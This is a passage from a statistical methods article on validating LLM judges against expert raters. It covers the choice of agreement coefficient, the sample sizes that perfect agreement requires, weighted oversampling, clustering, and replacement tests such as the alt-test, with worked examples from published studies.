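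Pradhan and colleagues recommend AC2 over alpha for skewed labels. They argue that if 90% of ratings fall in one category, the expected chance agreement in kappa and alpha is so high that the formula divides by a number close to zero. A few disagreements then lower the coefficient sharply even though the raters nearly always agree, while AC2 stays stable.

They are right about kappa and alpha, but their explanation of AC2 is wrong. In their appendix, AC2 divides by a quantity proportional to 1 − Σπₖ², which is essentially what alpha divides by when categories have no order. In the 200-answer example this quantity is 0.308, and dividing by it gives 0.68 again. AC1 reaches 0.86 because it uses 0.308 as the chance agreement and divides by the remaining 0.692. Their comparison of judges doesn't show the problem either, because it used grades for search relevance, and the badly skewed grades in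 their study were for hallucinations. On search relevance, GPT-4o's alpha of 0.70 lay between its two AC2 values.

The bigger objection to AC1 and AC2 is that they can stay high for a judge that never catches the rare failure. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) had models write code to predict risks in child welfare, healthcare and employment. One of the LLM judge's tasks was to decide whether each response described its own code accurately. One of the researchers also graded 105 of the responses and agreed with the judge on 102. The judge had called all 105 accurate and missed the three that weren't, so its specificity was zero. Kappa was 0.000, while AC1 works out at about 0.97.

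A program that accepts every answer can have a higher AC1 than a judge that catches most of the bad ones. If 95% of answers are good, the program's AC1 is 0.95, compared with 0.93 for the judge in the table above, which catches 70% of the bad answers. Kappa is 0 for the program and 0.50 for the judge.

Kappa gives a better warning than AC1 here, but it is very unstable when failures are this rare. If the judge had caught one of the three inaccurate descriptions without any false alarms, kappa would have risen from 0 to 0.49, and catching two would have raised it to 0.80. AC1 would have risen only from 0.97 to 0.98 and then 0.99. Neither coefficient can make up for having only three failures, which is obvious from the counts. The solution is to grade more bad answers.

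### A gap that chance agreement doesn't explain

A gap between exact match and kappa can also be wrongly attributed to chance correction. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 judges on three general-purpose benchmarks, including MT-Bench, where people picked the better of two chat answers or called a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, 0.511, although its exact match with the human labels was 0.849. For all 21 judges, kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points lower than exact match.

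Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to luck. They say that MT-Bench's three labels are balanced, so chance agreement is about one third. The kappa formula makes this easy to check, because rearranging it gives the chance agreement that the two published figures imply:

*C* = (*A* − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69.

If chance agreement (*C*) were one third, an exact match of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77. When both raters use the labels at similar rates, *C* reaches 0.69 only if about four in five verdicts have the same label, which is far from balanced. Under the same condition, balanced labels lower *C*, contrary to the study's claim that they raise it.

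More likely, the two figures cover different comparisons. The study's exact match leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, but its definition of kappa doesn't mention this exclusion. Suppose 15% of the human labels are ties, the rest are split evenly between the two sides, and the judge picks each side equally often but never calls a tie. It matches people on 84.9% of the comparisons that aren't ties, which is 72.2% of the full set. Chance agreement on the full set is then 42.5%, which gives a kappa of 0.52, close to the published 0.511.

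These numbers are hypothetical and don't prove that ties caused the gap. But the formula works much better on RewardBench, another of the benchmarks, where one answer in each pair is always the correct choice. The same model's exact match of 0.956 and kappa of 0.898 imply a chance agreement of 0.57, fairly close to the 0.50 expected for two balanced labels. If the MT-Bench gap comes largely from how the judges handle ties, it would be wrong to conclude that a third of their apparent skill was luck.

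The study's advice to report a chance-corrected figure and use more than one benchmark still makes sense. The 21 judges' kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Consistency across runs also doesn't guarantee agreement with the correct labels. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its JudgeBench verdicts, with an alpha of 0.979 across runs, but its kappa with the correct labels was only 0.289.

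### Why "substantial" is not a pass mark

Researchers often translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". The judge in the 200-answer example therefore has substantial agreement with the experts, even though it passes 30% of bad answers. If 98% of the answers were good, its agreement would be only fair, even if it recognised good and bad answers just as well as before.

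Something similar seems to have happened with a real judge, which Zhang and Coston used to decide whether models' responses acknowledged a particular statistical problem. They aimed for a kappa of at least 0.8. On responses by older Claude models, the judge agreed with the researcher on 82 of 90 child-welfare cases (about 91%), and kappa was 0.81. On newer models' responses across all three fields, it agreed on 95 of 105 (about 90%), but kappa was 0.53. These figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 0.52 to 0.80, and Zhang and Coston attribute the low kappa to highly imbalanced labels. They kept the judge after also looking at label frequencies and the kinds of errors it made, which was more sensible than applying the cutoff mechanically.

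Verbal labels for agreement don't transfer between statistics either. The judge that always added a point would have "poor", "fair" or "substantial" agreement, depending only on the weights used in kappa. For alpha, researchers commonly want at least 0.80 and accept 0.67 to 0.80 for tentative conclusions, while McCoy and colleagues note that AC1 has no standard bands. Their physicians had an alpha of 0.612, which is below even the tentative range, and an AC1 of 0.904, which would be "almost perfect" on the bands used for kappa.

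ICC has the same weakness, because it depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If *V* is 1 and the rater and error terms add up to 0.25, the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.80. On a set of more similar answers, where *V* is 0.25, the same rater and error terms give an ICC of 0.50.

The pass mark for a judge should be based on the decision its scores will inform, rather than on a universal threshold such as a kappa of 0.61. A hospital might require the judge to catch at least 95% of answers with a dangerous dose, and limit the share of good answers that the judge sends back to physicians.

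### What to report

| Grades | Minimum to report |
|---|---|
| Binary | All four counts, sensitivity, specificity, raw agreement and kappa |
| Ordinal | The full table of judge scores against expert scores, exact agreement, weighted kappa with its weights, and mean signed error |
| Numerical | Single-rater ICC for absolute agreement, mean signed error, and the average size of the error regardless of direction |

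AC1 or AC2 can accompany kappa when one label dominates, but shouldn't replace it or the counts. A study that uses its judge to rank answers should add a rank correlation. Every study should report the human baseline in the same statistic as the judge's agreement and give a confidence interval for each figure. It should also say whether it left out ties, disputed cases or anything else, and use the same cases for every statistic it compares.

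## How many cases are needed, and why perfect agreement on a few proves little

A judge that regularly disagrees with experts can still match them on all 20 cases in a validation set by luck. The highest disagreement rate that remains plausible after such a perfect result depends almost entirely on the number of cases.

### What zero disagreements rule out

Suppose the judge would disagree with the experts on a share *d* of all cases of this kind. If the validation cases are a random sample, the chance that all *n* of them are agreements is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. A judge that disagrees on 5% of cases has a 36% chance of a flawless 20, so the result is hardly evidence against a 5% rate. The chance falls to 5% when (1 − *d*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

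*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the exact 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one validation set in 20 would show perfect agreement. For more than about 30 cases, 3/*n* is a good approximation.

| Flawless cases | Disagreement could still be | Kappa could still be, if half the answers are bad | Kappa could still be, if a fifth are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
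| 20 | 13.9% | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The kappa columns use κ = 1 − *d*/(1 − *C*), where *C* is chance agreement. They are approximate because they treat *C* as known.

The same bound applies to specificity if *n* counts only the bad answers. If 4 of the 20 answers are bad and the judge rejects all four, its specificity could still be as low as 0.05^(1/4), or 0.47, which means it might miss about half of all bad answers.

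A team can also use the formula to plan how many cases to collect. A hospital that wants to show that its judge catches at least 95% of answers with a dangerous dose needs 59 such answers, and the judge has to catch all of them. If the judge misses one, the hospital needs 93 in total.

Standard software usually hides this uncertainty. A common approximation for the standard error of kappa is

√(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*) / (1 − *C*),

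where *A* is raw agreement. When *A* is 1, the standard error is zero, whether the team tested 5 cases or 5,000. The bootstrap has the same problem. It estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the cases the team already has. If all of those are agreements, every new sample has perfect agreement too, and the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00. Both methods infer the uncertainty from the disagreements in the data, so they fail when there aren't any. The exact bound doesn't have this problem, and a study with a perfect result should report it.

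### Other sources of a perfect score

The bound assumes that the team tested one fixed judge on randomly chosen cases. But teams often adjust the judge's prompt until it agrees with the experts, then report the agreement on those same cases.

A judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of agreeing with them on all 20 cases in a test. If a team tries ten judge prompts, each with 90% agreement and independent errors, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 73% (1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)¹⁰). Prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same cases, so the true chance is somewhere between 12% and 73%. Even so, the winning prompt's score is weak evidence of how well it will judge new answers.

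More cases make a perfect score by chance much less likely. With 50 cases, the best of the ten prompts would reach perfect agreement only about 5% of the time. But choosing the best prompt still inflates its score, even when that score isn't perfect. With 100 cases, the best of ten prompts that each have a true agreement rate of 90% will average about 94%.

The remedy is to tune the judge's prompt on one set of cases and measure its agreement with human labels on another. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends this, along with choosing at random which cases humans label. If the judge does badly and the team revises it, the new version needs a fresh test set, because repeated revisions against the same held-out cases gradually tune the judge to them.

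Hand-picked cases can have a similar effect. Suppose 60% of real answers are easy to grade, and the judge is right on 99% of those but only 75% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 89%, so it has an 11% chance of grading 20 random answers without a mistake. On 20 easy answers, the chance is 82%. Teams may select easy cases without meaning to, by using textbook examples or dropping cases that experts disagreed about.

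A small set may also contain only one label. If 5% of a model's answers are bad, 36% of random sets of 20 will contain no bad answers. On these sets, a program that accepts every answer would have 100% raw agreement and an AC1 of 1. Kappa would be undefined because its formula becomes zero divided by zero, and specificity could not be calculated because there would be no bad answers to reject.

A perfect score can be suspicious because experts make mistakes. If a single expert labels 20 cases and is right 85% of the time, a judge that is always right has only a 4% chance of matching every label. When a judge matches experts much better than experts match each other, the cases may have been unusually easy, or the experts may have seen the judge's verdicts before labeling.

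### Two published kappas of 1

Perfect kappas appear in published validations. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on chatbot replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. Four chatbots each answered 16 messages, giving 64 responses. Two people graded each response on seven yes/no criteria and settled their disagreements by discussion. Three LLM judges then graded the same responses.

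One judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a kappa of 1.00 on whether the response failed to suggest professional help, but 0.75 over all seven criteria. The lowest kappa for any judge on any criterion was 0.34, for Kimi K2.

The 1.00 therefore rests on 64 responses. Each judge graded every response 25 times, and the published kappas are averages over those runs, but regrading a response doesn't add a case. If the 64 responses are independent, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 4.6%. The four responses to each message may be similarly easy or hard to grade, though. In the extreme case where they always are, there are effectively only 16 cases, and the rate could be as high as 17.1%.

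The study doesn't report how many of the 64 responses lacked a referral, although its released data should show this. The only clue in the paper is the kappa of 0.97 on this criterion for a "jury" that took the majority vote of the three judges. If that reflects a single disagreement, at least 22 responses must have the rarer label, because with fewer, one disagreement would lower kappa further. Gemini's error rate on the rarer label could then be at most 12.7%. But if 0.97 is an average over runs and the disagreement occurred in only some of them, the rarer label could be much less common. With only five such responses, the bound would be 45%.

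The perfect kappa may still reflect a reliable judge. Reese and colleagues consider this the least ambiguous of their criteria, and a good model can plausibly tell whether a reply mentions a doctor or helpline. But there are reasons to expect a slightly lower figure on new responses. This kappa is the highest of 21 (three judges on seven criteria), so luck probably helped. The team also tuned the judges' prompts but doesn't say which responses it used. And the two human graders had no clinical training, which may matter little for spotting a referral but matters more for deciding whether a reply embellishes a delusion.

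The other example is RubricsTree (Zhang, Li and colleagues at Google Research, 2026), a system for grading health assistants. It has more than 100 yes/no criteria, and a language model selects the relevant ones for each question. Overall, agreement between its verdicts and those of a panel of one physician and five other health experts had a kappa of 0.787. By type of question, kappa was 1.000 for health data, 0.806 for action plans, 0.724 for symptoms and 0.657 for medical explanations.

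We can't put an interval on this 1.000 because the paper doesn't report how many of its 532 internal questions the experts graded, how many concerned health data, or how many verdicts of each kind there were. If the experts graded all 532, a quarter of the questions concerned health data, and each supplied one independent verdict, the disagreement rate could be as high as 2.2%. With only 20 verdicts, it could be as high as 13.9%. One answer can also supply verdicts on several criteria, and these are unlikely to be independent.

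The result may well be real, since checking whether an answer correctly uses a patient's recorded glucose level is easier than judging a medical explanation. But without the counts, the decimals in 1.000 don't mean much. The overall figure of 0.787 is probably a better guide to the system, although it has no confidence interval either.

### How many cases to plan for

Kim (2026) observes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that studies don't typically justify the size of their validation sets. Calculating the size isn't difficult. A team needs a rough guess at the result, perhaps from a small pilot, and has to decide how much uncertainty it can accept.

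In the 200-answer example, raw agreement was 0.90 and chance agreement 0.692, so the standard error of kappa is √(0.09/200)/0.308, or 0.069. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side, so kappa is 0.68 ± 0.13. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of cases, so halving its width takes four times as many. Estimating kappa to within ±0.10 takes about 365 cases, and to within ±0.05 about 1,460.

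Specificity is less certain than sensitivity because the estimate uses only 40 bad answers. The judge rejected 28 of them, which gives a specificity of 0.70 with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.82. The judge might therefore miss from 18% to 45% of bad answers. The sensitivity estimate uses 160 good answers, and its interval is much narrower, from 0.90 to 0.97.

For numerical scores, the interval for the ICC between a judge and one expert depends heavily on the ICC itself. To know it to within ±*h*, a team needs roughly

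*n* = 1 + 1.96²(1 − ICC²)² / *h*²

cases, assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed and neither rater is systematically more generous.

| Statistic and expected value | Cases for ±0.10 | Cases for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa of 0.68, a fifth of answers bad | 365 | 1,460 |
| Specificity of 0.70 | 81 bad answers | 323 bad answers |
| ICC of 0.80 | 51 | 200 |
| ICC of 0.50 | 217 | 865 |

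Kim also describes a bound that Unell and colleagues derived in 2025 for the number of cases needed to estimate an ICC within a chosen tolerance. It is a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sample gives a badly wrong estimate. Such bounds usually overestimate the number of cases needed. For a plain agreement rate, the simplest bound of this kind gives 185 cases for ±0.10 with 95% confidence, whatever the true rate is, while the usual approximation gives only 35 if the rate is near 90%. The larger number is safer when a team has no idea what rate to expect.

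Sometimes a team only wants to show that kappa is above a minimum. Cantor published a formula for this in 1996, and Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, use a version of it:

*n* = (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)² *A*₀(1 − *A*₀) / ((κ₁ − κ₀)²(1 − *C*)²).

Here κ₀ is the minimum kappa, κ₁ is the kappa the team expects, and *A*₀ is the raw agreement that corresponds to κ₀. The two *z* values set the risk of passing a judge whose true kappa is only κ₀ and the risk of failing one whose true kappa is κ₁.

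Ping and colleagues used a judge to decide whether medical chatbots gave in to users' false claims. They wanted to show that its kappa was above 0.60 and expected about 0.80. With equal numbers of both verdicts, *C* is 0.5 and *A*₀ is 0.8. The formula then gives 173 cases for a 5% risk of each kind of error.

The number of cases needed depends heavily on the inputs. If the team expected a kappa of 0.70 instead of 0.80, it would need about 690 cases, because the gap it has to detect is half as large. If it still expected 0.80 but only a fifth of the cases had the rarer label, it would need about 295, and if only 5% did, it would need about 1,100.

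Tests of whether a judge could replace an expert also need a fair number of cases. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), the main statistic still changed by up to 0.05 between 200 and 300 items.

### Finding enough bad answers

All these numbers rise when bad answers are rare, because those answers provide most of the evidence of whether a judge can spot them. In a set of 100 answers with two bad ones, missing one lowers kappa from 1.00 to 0.66. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) notes that changing one label can also shift alpha dramatically in sets of 100 texts with a rare label.

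With random sampling, the total number of cases therefore depends on how common bad answers are.

| Share of answers that are bad | Random cases to know a specificity of 0.70 to ±0.10 | Random cases to find 59 bad answers, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 405 | 295 |
| 5% | 1,620 | 1,180 |
| 2% | 4,050 | 2,950 |

At seven minutes per answer, labelling 1,620 answers would take one expert 189 hours, and more than 90% of the answers would be good.

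A team can reduce this by oversampling, or labelling a larger share of the answers likely to be bad. It then has to reweight the results to reflect the original mix of answers. Each label's weight is one divided by the answer's chance of selection, so an answer from a group sampled at one in five counts as five answers.

The obvious method is to label everything the judge rejected and a sample of what it accepted. Suppose a model gives 2,000 answers, of which 100 are bad, and the judge has the usual sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.70. It rejects 70 bad answers and 95 good ones, and accepts 30 bad answers and 1,805 good ones. The experts label all 165 rejected answers and one in five of the accepted ones. That sample of accepted answers contains 367 answers, of which about six are bad.

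Without weights, the judge seems to have caught 70 of 76 bad answers, for a specificity of 0.92. With weights, the six misses count as 30, so specificity falls to 70/100, or 0.70.

The weighted estimate is no more precise than one from a random sample of the same size. The experts have seen many more bad answers, but the judge caught nearly all of them. The main uncertainty is how many the judge missed, and the experts have found only six of those.

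It's better to choose cases using a signal that doesn't come from the judge, such as warnings from a different model or complaints from users. Suppose a second model flags 400 of the 2,000 answers, including 90 of the 100 bad ones. The experts label half of the flagged answers and a fifth of the rest. These 520 labels will include about 47 bad answers, compared with 26 in a random sample of the same size. If the judge is equally good at catching flagged and unflagged faults, they estimate specificity as precisely as about 870 random labels would. The saving is smaller if both models miss the same faults. The experts still need to label some unflagged answers, because otherwise the team can't learn about faults the second model missed.

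*Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used a second model in this way to validate a judge of numerical finance answers. DeepSeek was the main judge, and Claude Sonnet 5 independently marked 3,000 of the same answers, disagreeing with DeepSeek on 252. One of the researchers labelled those 252, plus 252 on which the models agreed, without seeing either model's verdict. After weighting, DeepSeek agreed with the researcher on 91.4% of answers, with a kappa of 0.83. Going by the published figures, unweighted agreement would have been only about 77%, because half of the labels came from the 8% of answers on which the models disagreed.

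Oversampling the answers on which the two judges differed made the comparison between them more precise, because it depends only on those answers. A random sample of 504 would have included about 42 of them, but Ye and colleagues included all 252, and the researcher sided with DeepSeek on three in five. Oversampling didn't make the 91.4% more precise than 504 random labels would have. The best cases to oversample therefore depend on what the team wants to find out.

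Ping and colleagues' validation shows what can go wrong without weights. Their judge found that chatbots gave in to the false claim in only 4.65% of trials, so a random sample would have contained few such cases. They chose 480 validation items, about half with each verdict, and report a kappa of 0.866 between the judge and the human labels. In a balanced set, this means the judge and the human labels disagreed on about 32 items.

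The kappa appears to be unweighted, and its meaning for the full study depends on which items those 32 were. If the judge had wrongly accused the chatbot in all 32, the true rate of giving in would be about 4%, and kappa at the natural mix would be above 0.9. If the judge had missed the chatbot giving in on all 32, about 13% of the trials it cleared would be wrong, the true rate would be about 17%, and kappa would be below 0.4. Readers can't distinguish between these two extreme cases from the published kappa alone, but they could from the four counts.

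### When cases share a question

The calculations so far assume that cases are independent, but Ping and colleagues' 480 items came from only ten medical questions, 48 per question. Items on the same question share a correct answer and a false claim, so if the judge is wrong about one question, it may get many of that question's items wrong.

The design effect measures how much information this costs:

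design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of items per question and *ρ* is the correlation between items on the same question in whether the judge and the rater agree. With 48 items per question and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1 + 47 × 0.05, or 3.35. The 480 items are then worth about as much as 143 independent ones (480/3.35).

Ping and colleagues took this into account when planning the study. They multiplied Cantor's 173 cases by 3.35, and then by 0.75 because averaging the kappas of two human raters reduces noise. This gave 435 items. But the 0.866 they report compares the judge with one set of labels, which the raters produced by settling their disagreements, rather than averaging two kappas. Without the 0.75 discount, the plan would need about 580 items.

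The shortfall doesn't undermine their main claim. With 143 effective cases, the interval for kappa is about 0.866 ± 0.08, compared with ± 0.04 if all 480 were independent. Either way, the whole interval is above their minimum of 0.60.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.01 the study would have 327 effective cases, and at 0.20 only 46. At 0.05, adding items to the same ten questions wouldn't help much, because the effective number can never exceed 200, the number of questions divided by *ρ*. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives this limit for a single cluster, where some targets can't be reached however many judgments a team collects.

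Using more questions is far more effective.

| Design, 480 items in total | Effective cases if *ρ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 10 questions, 48 items each | 143 |
| 48 questions, 10 items each | 331 |
| 96 questions, 5 items each | 400 |
| 480 questions, 1 item each | 480 |

Experts work faster when they already know the question, so a few items per question may be a sensible compromise. Items that share a question form a cluster. In clinical data, the cluster may instead be a patient, whose record supplies many statements to check, and for a legal tool it may be a contract. A bootstrap should resample whole clusters rather than single items, as Ping and colleagues planned to do. Even then, the resulting confidence interval is rough with only ten clusters.

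### Choosing cases with other models

When expert labels are very expensive, a team may get more out of a small number of them by choosing the cases carefully. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating an ICC or another correlation-type measure between a judge and experts.

The judge and several other language models first score every answer, which is cheap. The method measures the judge's agreement with the other models on the full set. It then draws 20 random subsets of the size the team can afford to have experts label, and picks the one where that agreement is closest to the full-set figure. Experts label only that subset. The idea is that if a subset reflects the judge's agreement with other models well, it should also reflect its agreement with experts well.

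Unell and colleagues tested this on 15 sets of human ratings, using each of five models as the judge and between 5 and 50 labels. On average, the method's estimates were 18.7% closer to the true value than those from random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. On MedVAL, a set of medical texts, 25 chosen labels estimated an ICC as well as 50 random ones. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour, this saved $1,041.67.

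A team that uses the method once can't count on these average gains. The method beat random selection in only 53.8% of single trials, and with 50 labels it won less than half of the trials for ICC and alpha. One likely explanation is that it mostly avoids the worst samples and does little to improve typical ones.

The method can also fail if the other models all miss the same errors as the judge. The subset can then look representative but contain too few of the answers that experts would reject. Because the selection isn't random, the usual confidence intervals don't strictly apply.

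These tests also use few labels. Even if 25 chosen labels are as informative as 50 random ones, an ICC near 0.80 would be uncertain by about ±0.10, and one near 0.50 by about ±0.21. That is precise enough to reject a clearly bad judge early in development, but not to show that a judge reliably catches dangerous answers. If 5% of answers are dangerous, a sample of 50 would contain only two or three of them.

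## Testing whether a judge can replace an expert

A replacement test is a statistical test of whether a judge agrees with a panel of experts about as well as one of its members does. Unlike a simple comparison of the judge's agreement with the human baseline, it sets rules in advance for how close the two figures must be and how to account for chance in the gap between them, and the judge either passes or fails.

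### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced the alt-test, which requires at least three experts who have graded the same cases. The test leaves out one expert at a time and treats the others' verdicts as the standard.

Suppose the panel consists of experts A, B and C, and the test leaves out A. For each case, the test counts how many of B and C agreed with A's verdict and how many agreed with the judge's. The case counts for whichever of A and the judge had more agreement, or for both if they tied, which is common. For numerical scores, the test compares how far the judge's score and A's score are from the scores B and C gave.

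Let *J* be the share of cases on which the judge did at least as well as the expert, and *H* the share on which the expert did at least as well as the judge. The expert's lead is *H* − *J*. The judge wins the comparison if the data show that this lead is smaller than a margin *ε*, which the team chooses beforehand. The test statistic is

*t* = (*H* − *J* − *ε*) / (*s*/√*n*),

where *n* is the number of cases. To get *s*, give each case +1 if the expert was closer to the others, −1 if the judge was closer and 0 for a tie, and take the standard deviation.

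Suppose 100 cases turn out like this:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Judge and expert tie | 65 |
| Expert closer to the others | 20 |
| Judge closer to the others | 15 |

The judge does at least as well as the expert on 80% of cases (65 + 15), and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 85% (65 + 20). The expert's lead is 0.05, and *s*/√*n* is 0.059. With a margin of 0.2, *t* is (0.05 − 0.2)/0.059, or about −2.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.006, so the judge wins. With a margin of 0.1, *t* is about −0.85 and the p-value is about 0.20, so the judge doesn't win, but 100 cases are too few to show whether it is worse than the expert by more than 0.1.

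Repeating the comparison for each expert gives the judge several chances to win by luck, and the results aren't independent because they use the same labels. The alt-test therefore applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which sets stricter limits than the usual 0.05. With three experts, the limits are 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the middle one and 0.027 for the largest. The test counts the largest p-value that is within its limit, and any smaller ones, as wins. If the p-values are 0.006, 0.015 and 0.30, the judge has two wins.

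The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts, which means two when there are three. It can pass while losing badly to the third, who may be the most careful. Calderon and colleagues note that high-stakes fields can require more wins.

A team should run the test separately for each criterion, because an overall pass can hide poor results on some of them. In one of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, students scored photographs of skin lesions for features related to melanoma. All the models that could read images passed the test for colour features, but they did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

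### How wide the margin should be

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. The margin is larger for experts mainly because they cost more, so replacing them saves more and can justify a larger loss. A larger margin also makes it easier for a good judge to pass with few cases. In their simulations, a judge exactly as reliable as the annotators could pass at 0.2 with fewer than 50 cases, but not at margins below 0.1.

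The economic argument for replacing experts with an LLM judge suits researchers who want to label thousands of texts and can't afford experts for all of them. It works badly in medicine because the fields with the most expensive experts are often those where mistakes do the most harm.

The margin is also looser than it sounds. Suppose three experts choose between accept and reject, each is right on 85% of cases, and their errors are independent. When the two remaining experts disagree with each other, the judge and the left-out expert each match exactly one of them. The case is then a tie even if the judge is wrong, and these ties shrink the expert's lead. If the judge is right on a share *a* of cases, the expert's expected lead is

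0.70 × (0.85 − *a*).

A lead of 0.2 corresponds to a judge that is right on only 56% of cases. A judge must be right more often than that to pass, because the data must show that the lead is below 0.2. With 200 cases, a judge that is right 70% of the time would usually pass, even though it makes twice as many mistakes as the experts. Reducing the margin to 0.1 raises the limit from 56% to 71%.

A hospital shouldn't accept a margin of 0.2 by default for a criterion where a missed fault could injure someone. Calderon and colleagues allow any margin that a team can justify, and they list the consequences of mistakes as one possible justification. A judge can meet a stricter margin. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, used a margin of zero, and its judge, an ensemble of models, won against all three legal experts. However, the judges in a German law study failed the alt-test.

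A team should write down its chosen margin before seeing the results, because it could get almost any verdict by choosing the margin afterwards. Across the ten datasets, nearly every model passed at margins above 0.3 and nearly every one failed below 0.05.

### What 50 to 100 cases establish

Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to have at least three people label 50 to 100 cases. They chose this range by checking how many cases the best model in each dataset needed to pass. With a margin of 0.2, it usually passed with fewer than 100 cases, and in half the datasets with fewer than 50. With a margin of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150, and in three datasets it failed however many cases they used.

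Only those three datasets had expert annotators, so the advice rests mostly on comparisons with students and crowd workers, which is a weak basis for planning a study with physicians. The models were also from the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones do better. On one of the three datasets, a set of graded news summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro has since won against all three experts at a margin of 0.1.

Testing 50 to 100 cases is enough mainly because the margin is wide. In the worked example, which uses 100 cases, the 95% interval for the expert's lead runs from about −0.07 to 0.17. This can't show whether the judge is somewhat better than the expert or clearly worse, but it can show that the expert's lead is probably below 0.2.

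A stricter margin requires many more cases. If the judge and the expert were equally good and tied as often as in the example, the judge would have only about a one-in-three chance of winning a comparison with 100 cases and a margin of 0.1. The team would need about 300 cases to raise that chance to four in five.

### Testing without a fixed panel

The alt-test also needs each expert to grade enough cases, preferably at least 30. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a study of a reasoning method for language models, 288 people each compared ten pairs of texts. The study had plenty of labels in total, but far too few from each person to compare the judge with individuals, so the judge's number of wins was uninformative. Hospitals could easily have the same problem if many physicians each grade only a handful of answers.

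*AltRA-Test*, published in November 2026, describes a test that avoids this by ignoring who gave each label. It works by resampling:

1. Draw a random sample of cases, with replacement, and three expert labels for each case.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these all-expert panels.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each case with the judge's, and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, alpha falls by less than the margin.

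The margin is 10% of the experts' disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − α). Replacing one expert may lower alpha by at most 0.04 if the experts' alpha is 0.60, and by at most 0.01 if it is 0.90. The margin is therefore narrower when experts agree closely, whereas the alt-test's suggested margin is widest when the annotators are experts.

How much worse than the experts can the judge be? The study derives a formula for the change in alpha when the judge and the experts use each label equally often. With panels of three, it implies that the judge may disagree with an expert up to 15% more often than the experts disagree with one another. For the experts who are right on 85% of cases, and with equal numbers of good and bad answers, that makes this test much stricter than the alt-test:

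| Test and margin | Judge accuracy at the limit |
|---|---|
| Alt-test, margin of 0.2 | 56% |
| Alt-test, margin of 0.1 | 71% |
| *AltRA-Test*, 10% of disagreement | 80% |

A judge at the limit would rarely pass, so in practice it has to be more accurate than this.

The test did well in simulations with four possible labels, where the researchers knew the correct labels and controlled how often the judge and the annotators were wrong. Judges that were more reliable than the annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 cases and 98% of the time with 200. Less reliable judges passed less than 5% of the time. With only two possible labels, as in accept-or-reject grading, the more reliable judges passed only 82% of the time with 200 cases.

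The researchers tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video, and the models passed in 71 of 201 judge–dataset pairs. The count rises to 95 if a judge needs to pass with only one of up to five prompting methods, though some of the extra passes are probably luck. Results depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed at guessing the star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed at rating how lonely a writer was, where the human annotators had an alpha of 0.90. None of the datasets consisted of graded medical or legal answers, so the overall pass rate is a poor guide to those fields.

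One dataset, of everyday images, had known correct labels, which made it possible to check whether the judges that passed were accurate. The human annotators averaged 94% accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but the annotators made few mistakes on these images, and experts grading difficult medical answers may make many more.

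The choice of test can change whether a judge passes. In 94 comparisons where both tests were possible, the resampling test and the alt-test at a margin of 0.1 gave the same result 68 times. The resampling test passed 44 judges and the alt-test passed 42, so much of that agreement could arise by chance, and kappa between the two tests is only about 0.44. On a set of texts labelled for irony, the resampling test passed nine judges and the alt-test passed none. These datasets have no correct labels, so nobody knows which test was right. A team should therefore choose both its test and its margin in advance.

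### Why equivalence is usually the wrong goal

The Statistical Turing Test, which He, Leng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaces each annotator in turn with the LLM and checks whether the group's alpha stays about the same. The LLM fails if alpha falls or rises too much, whereas the two tests above let a judge pass if it is better than the experts.

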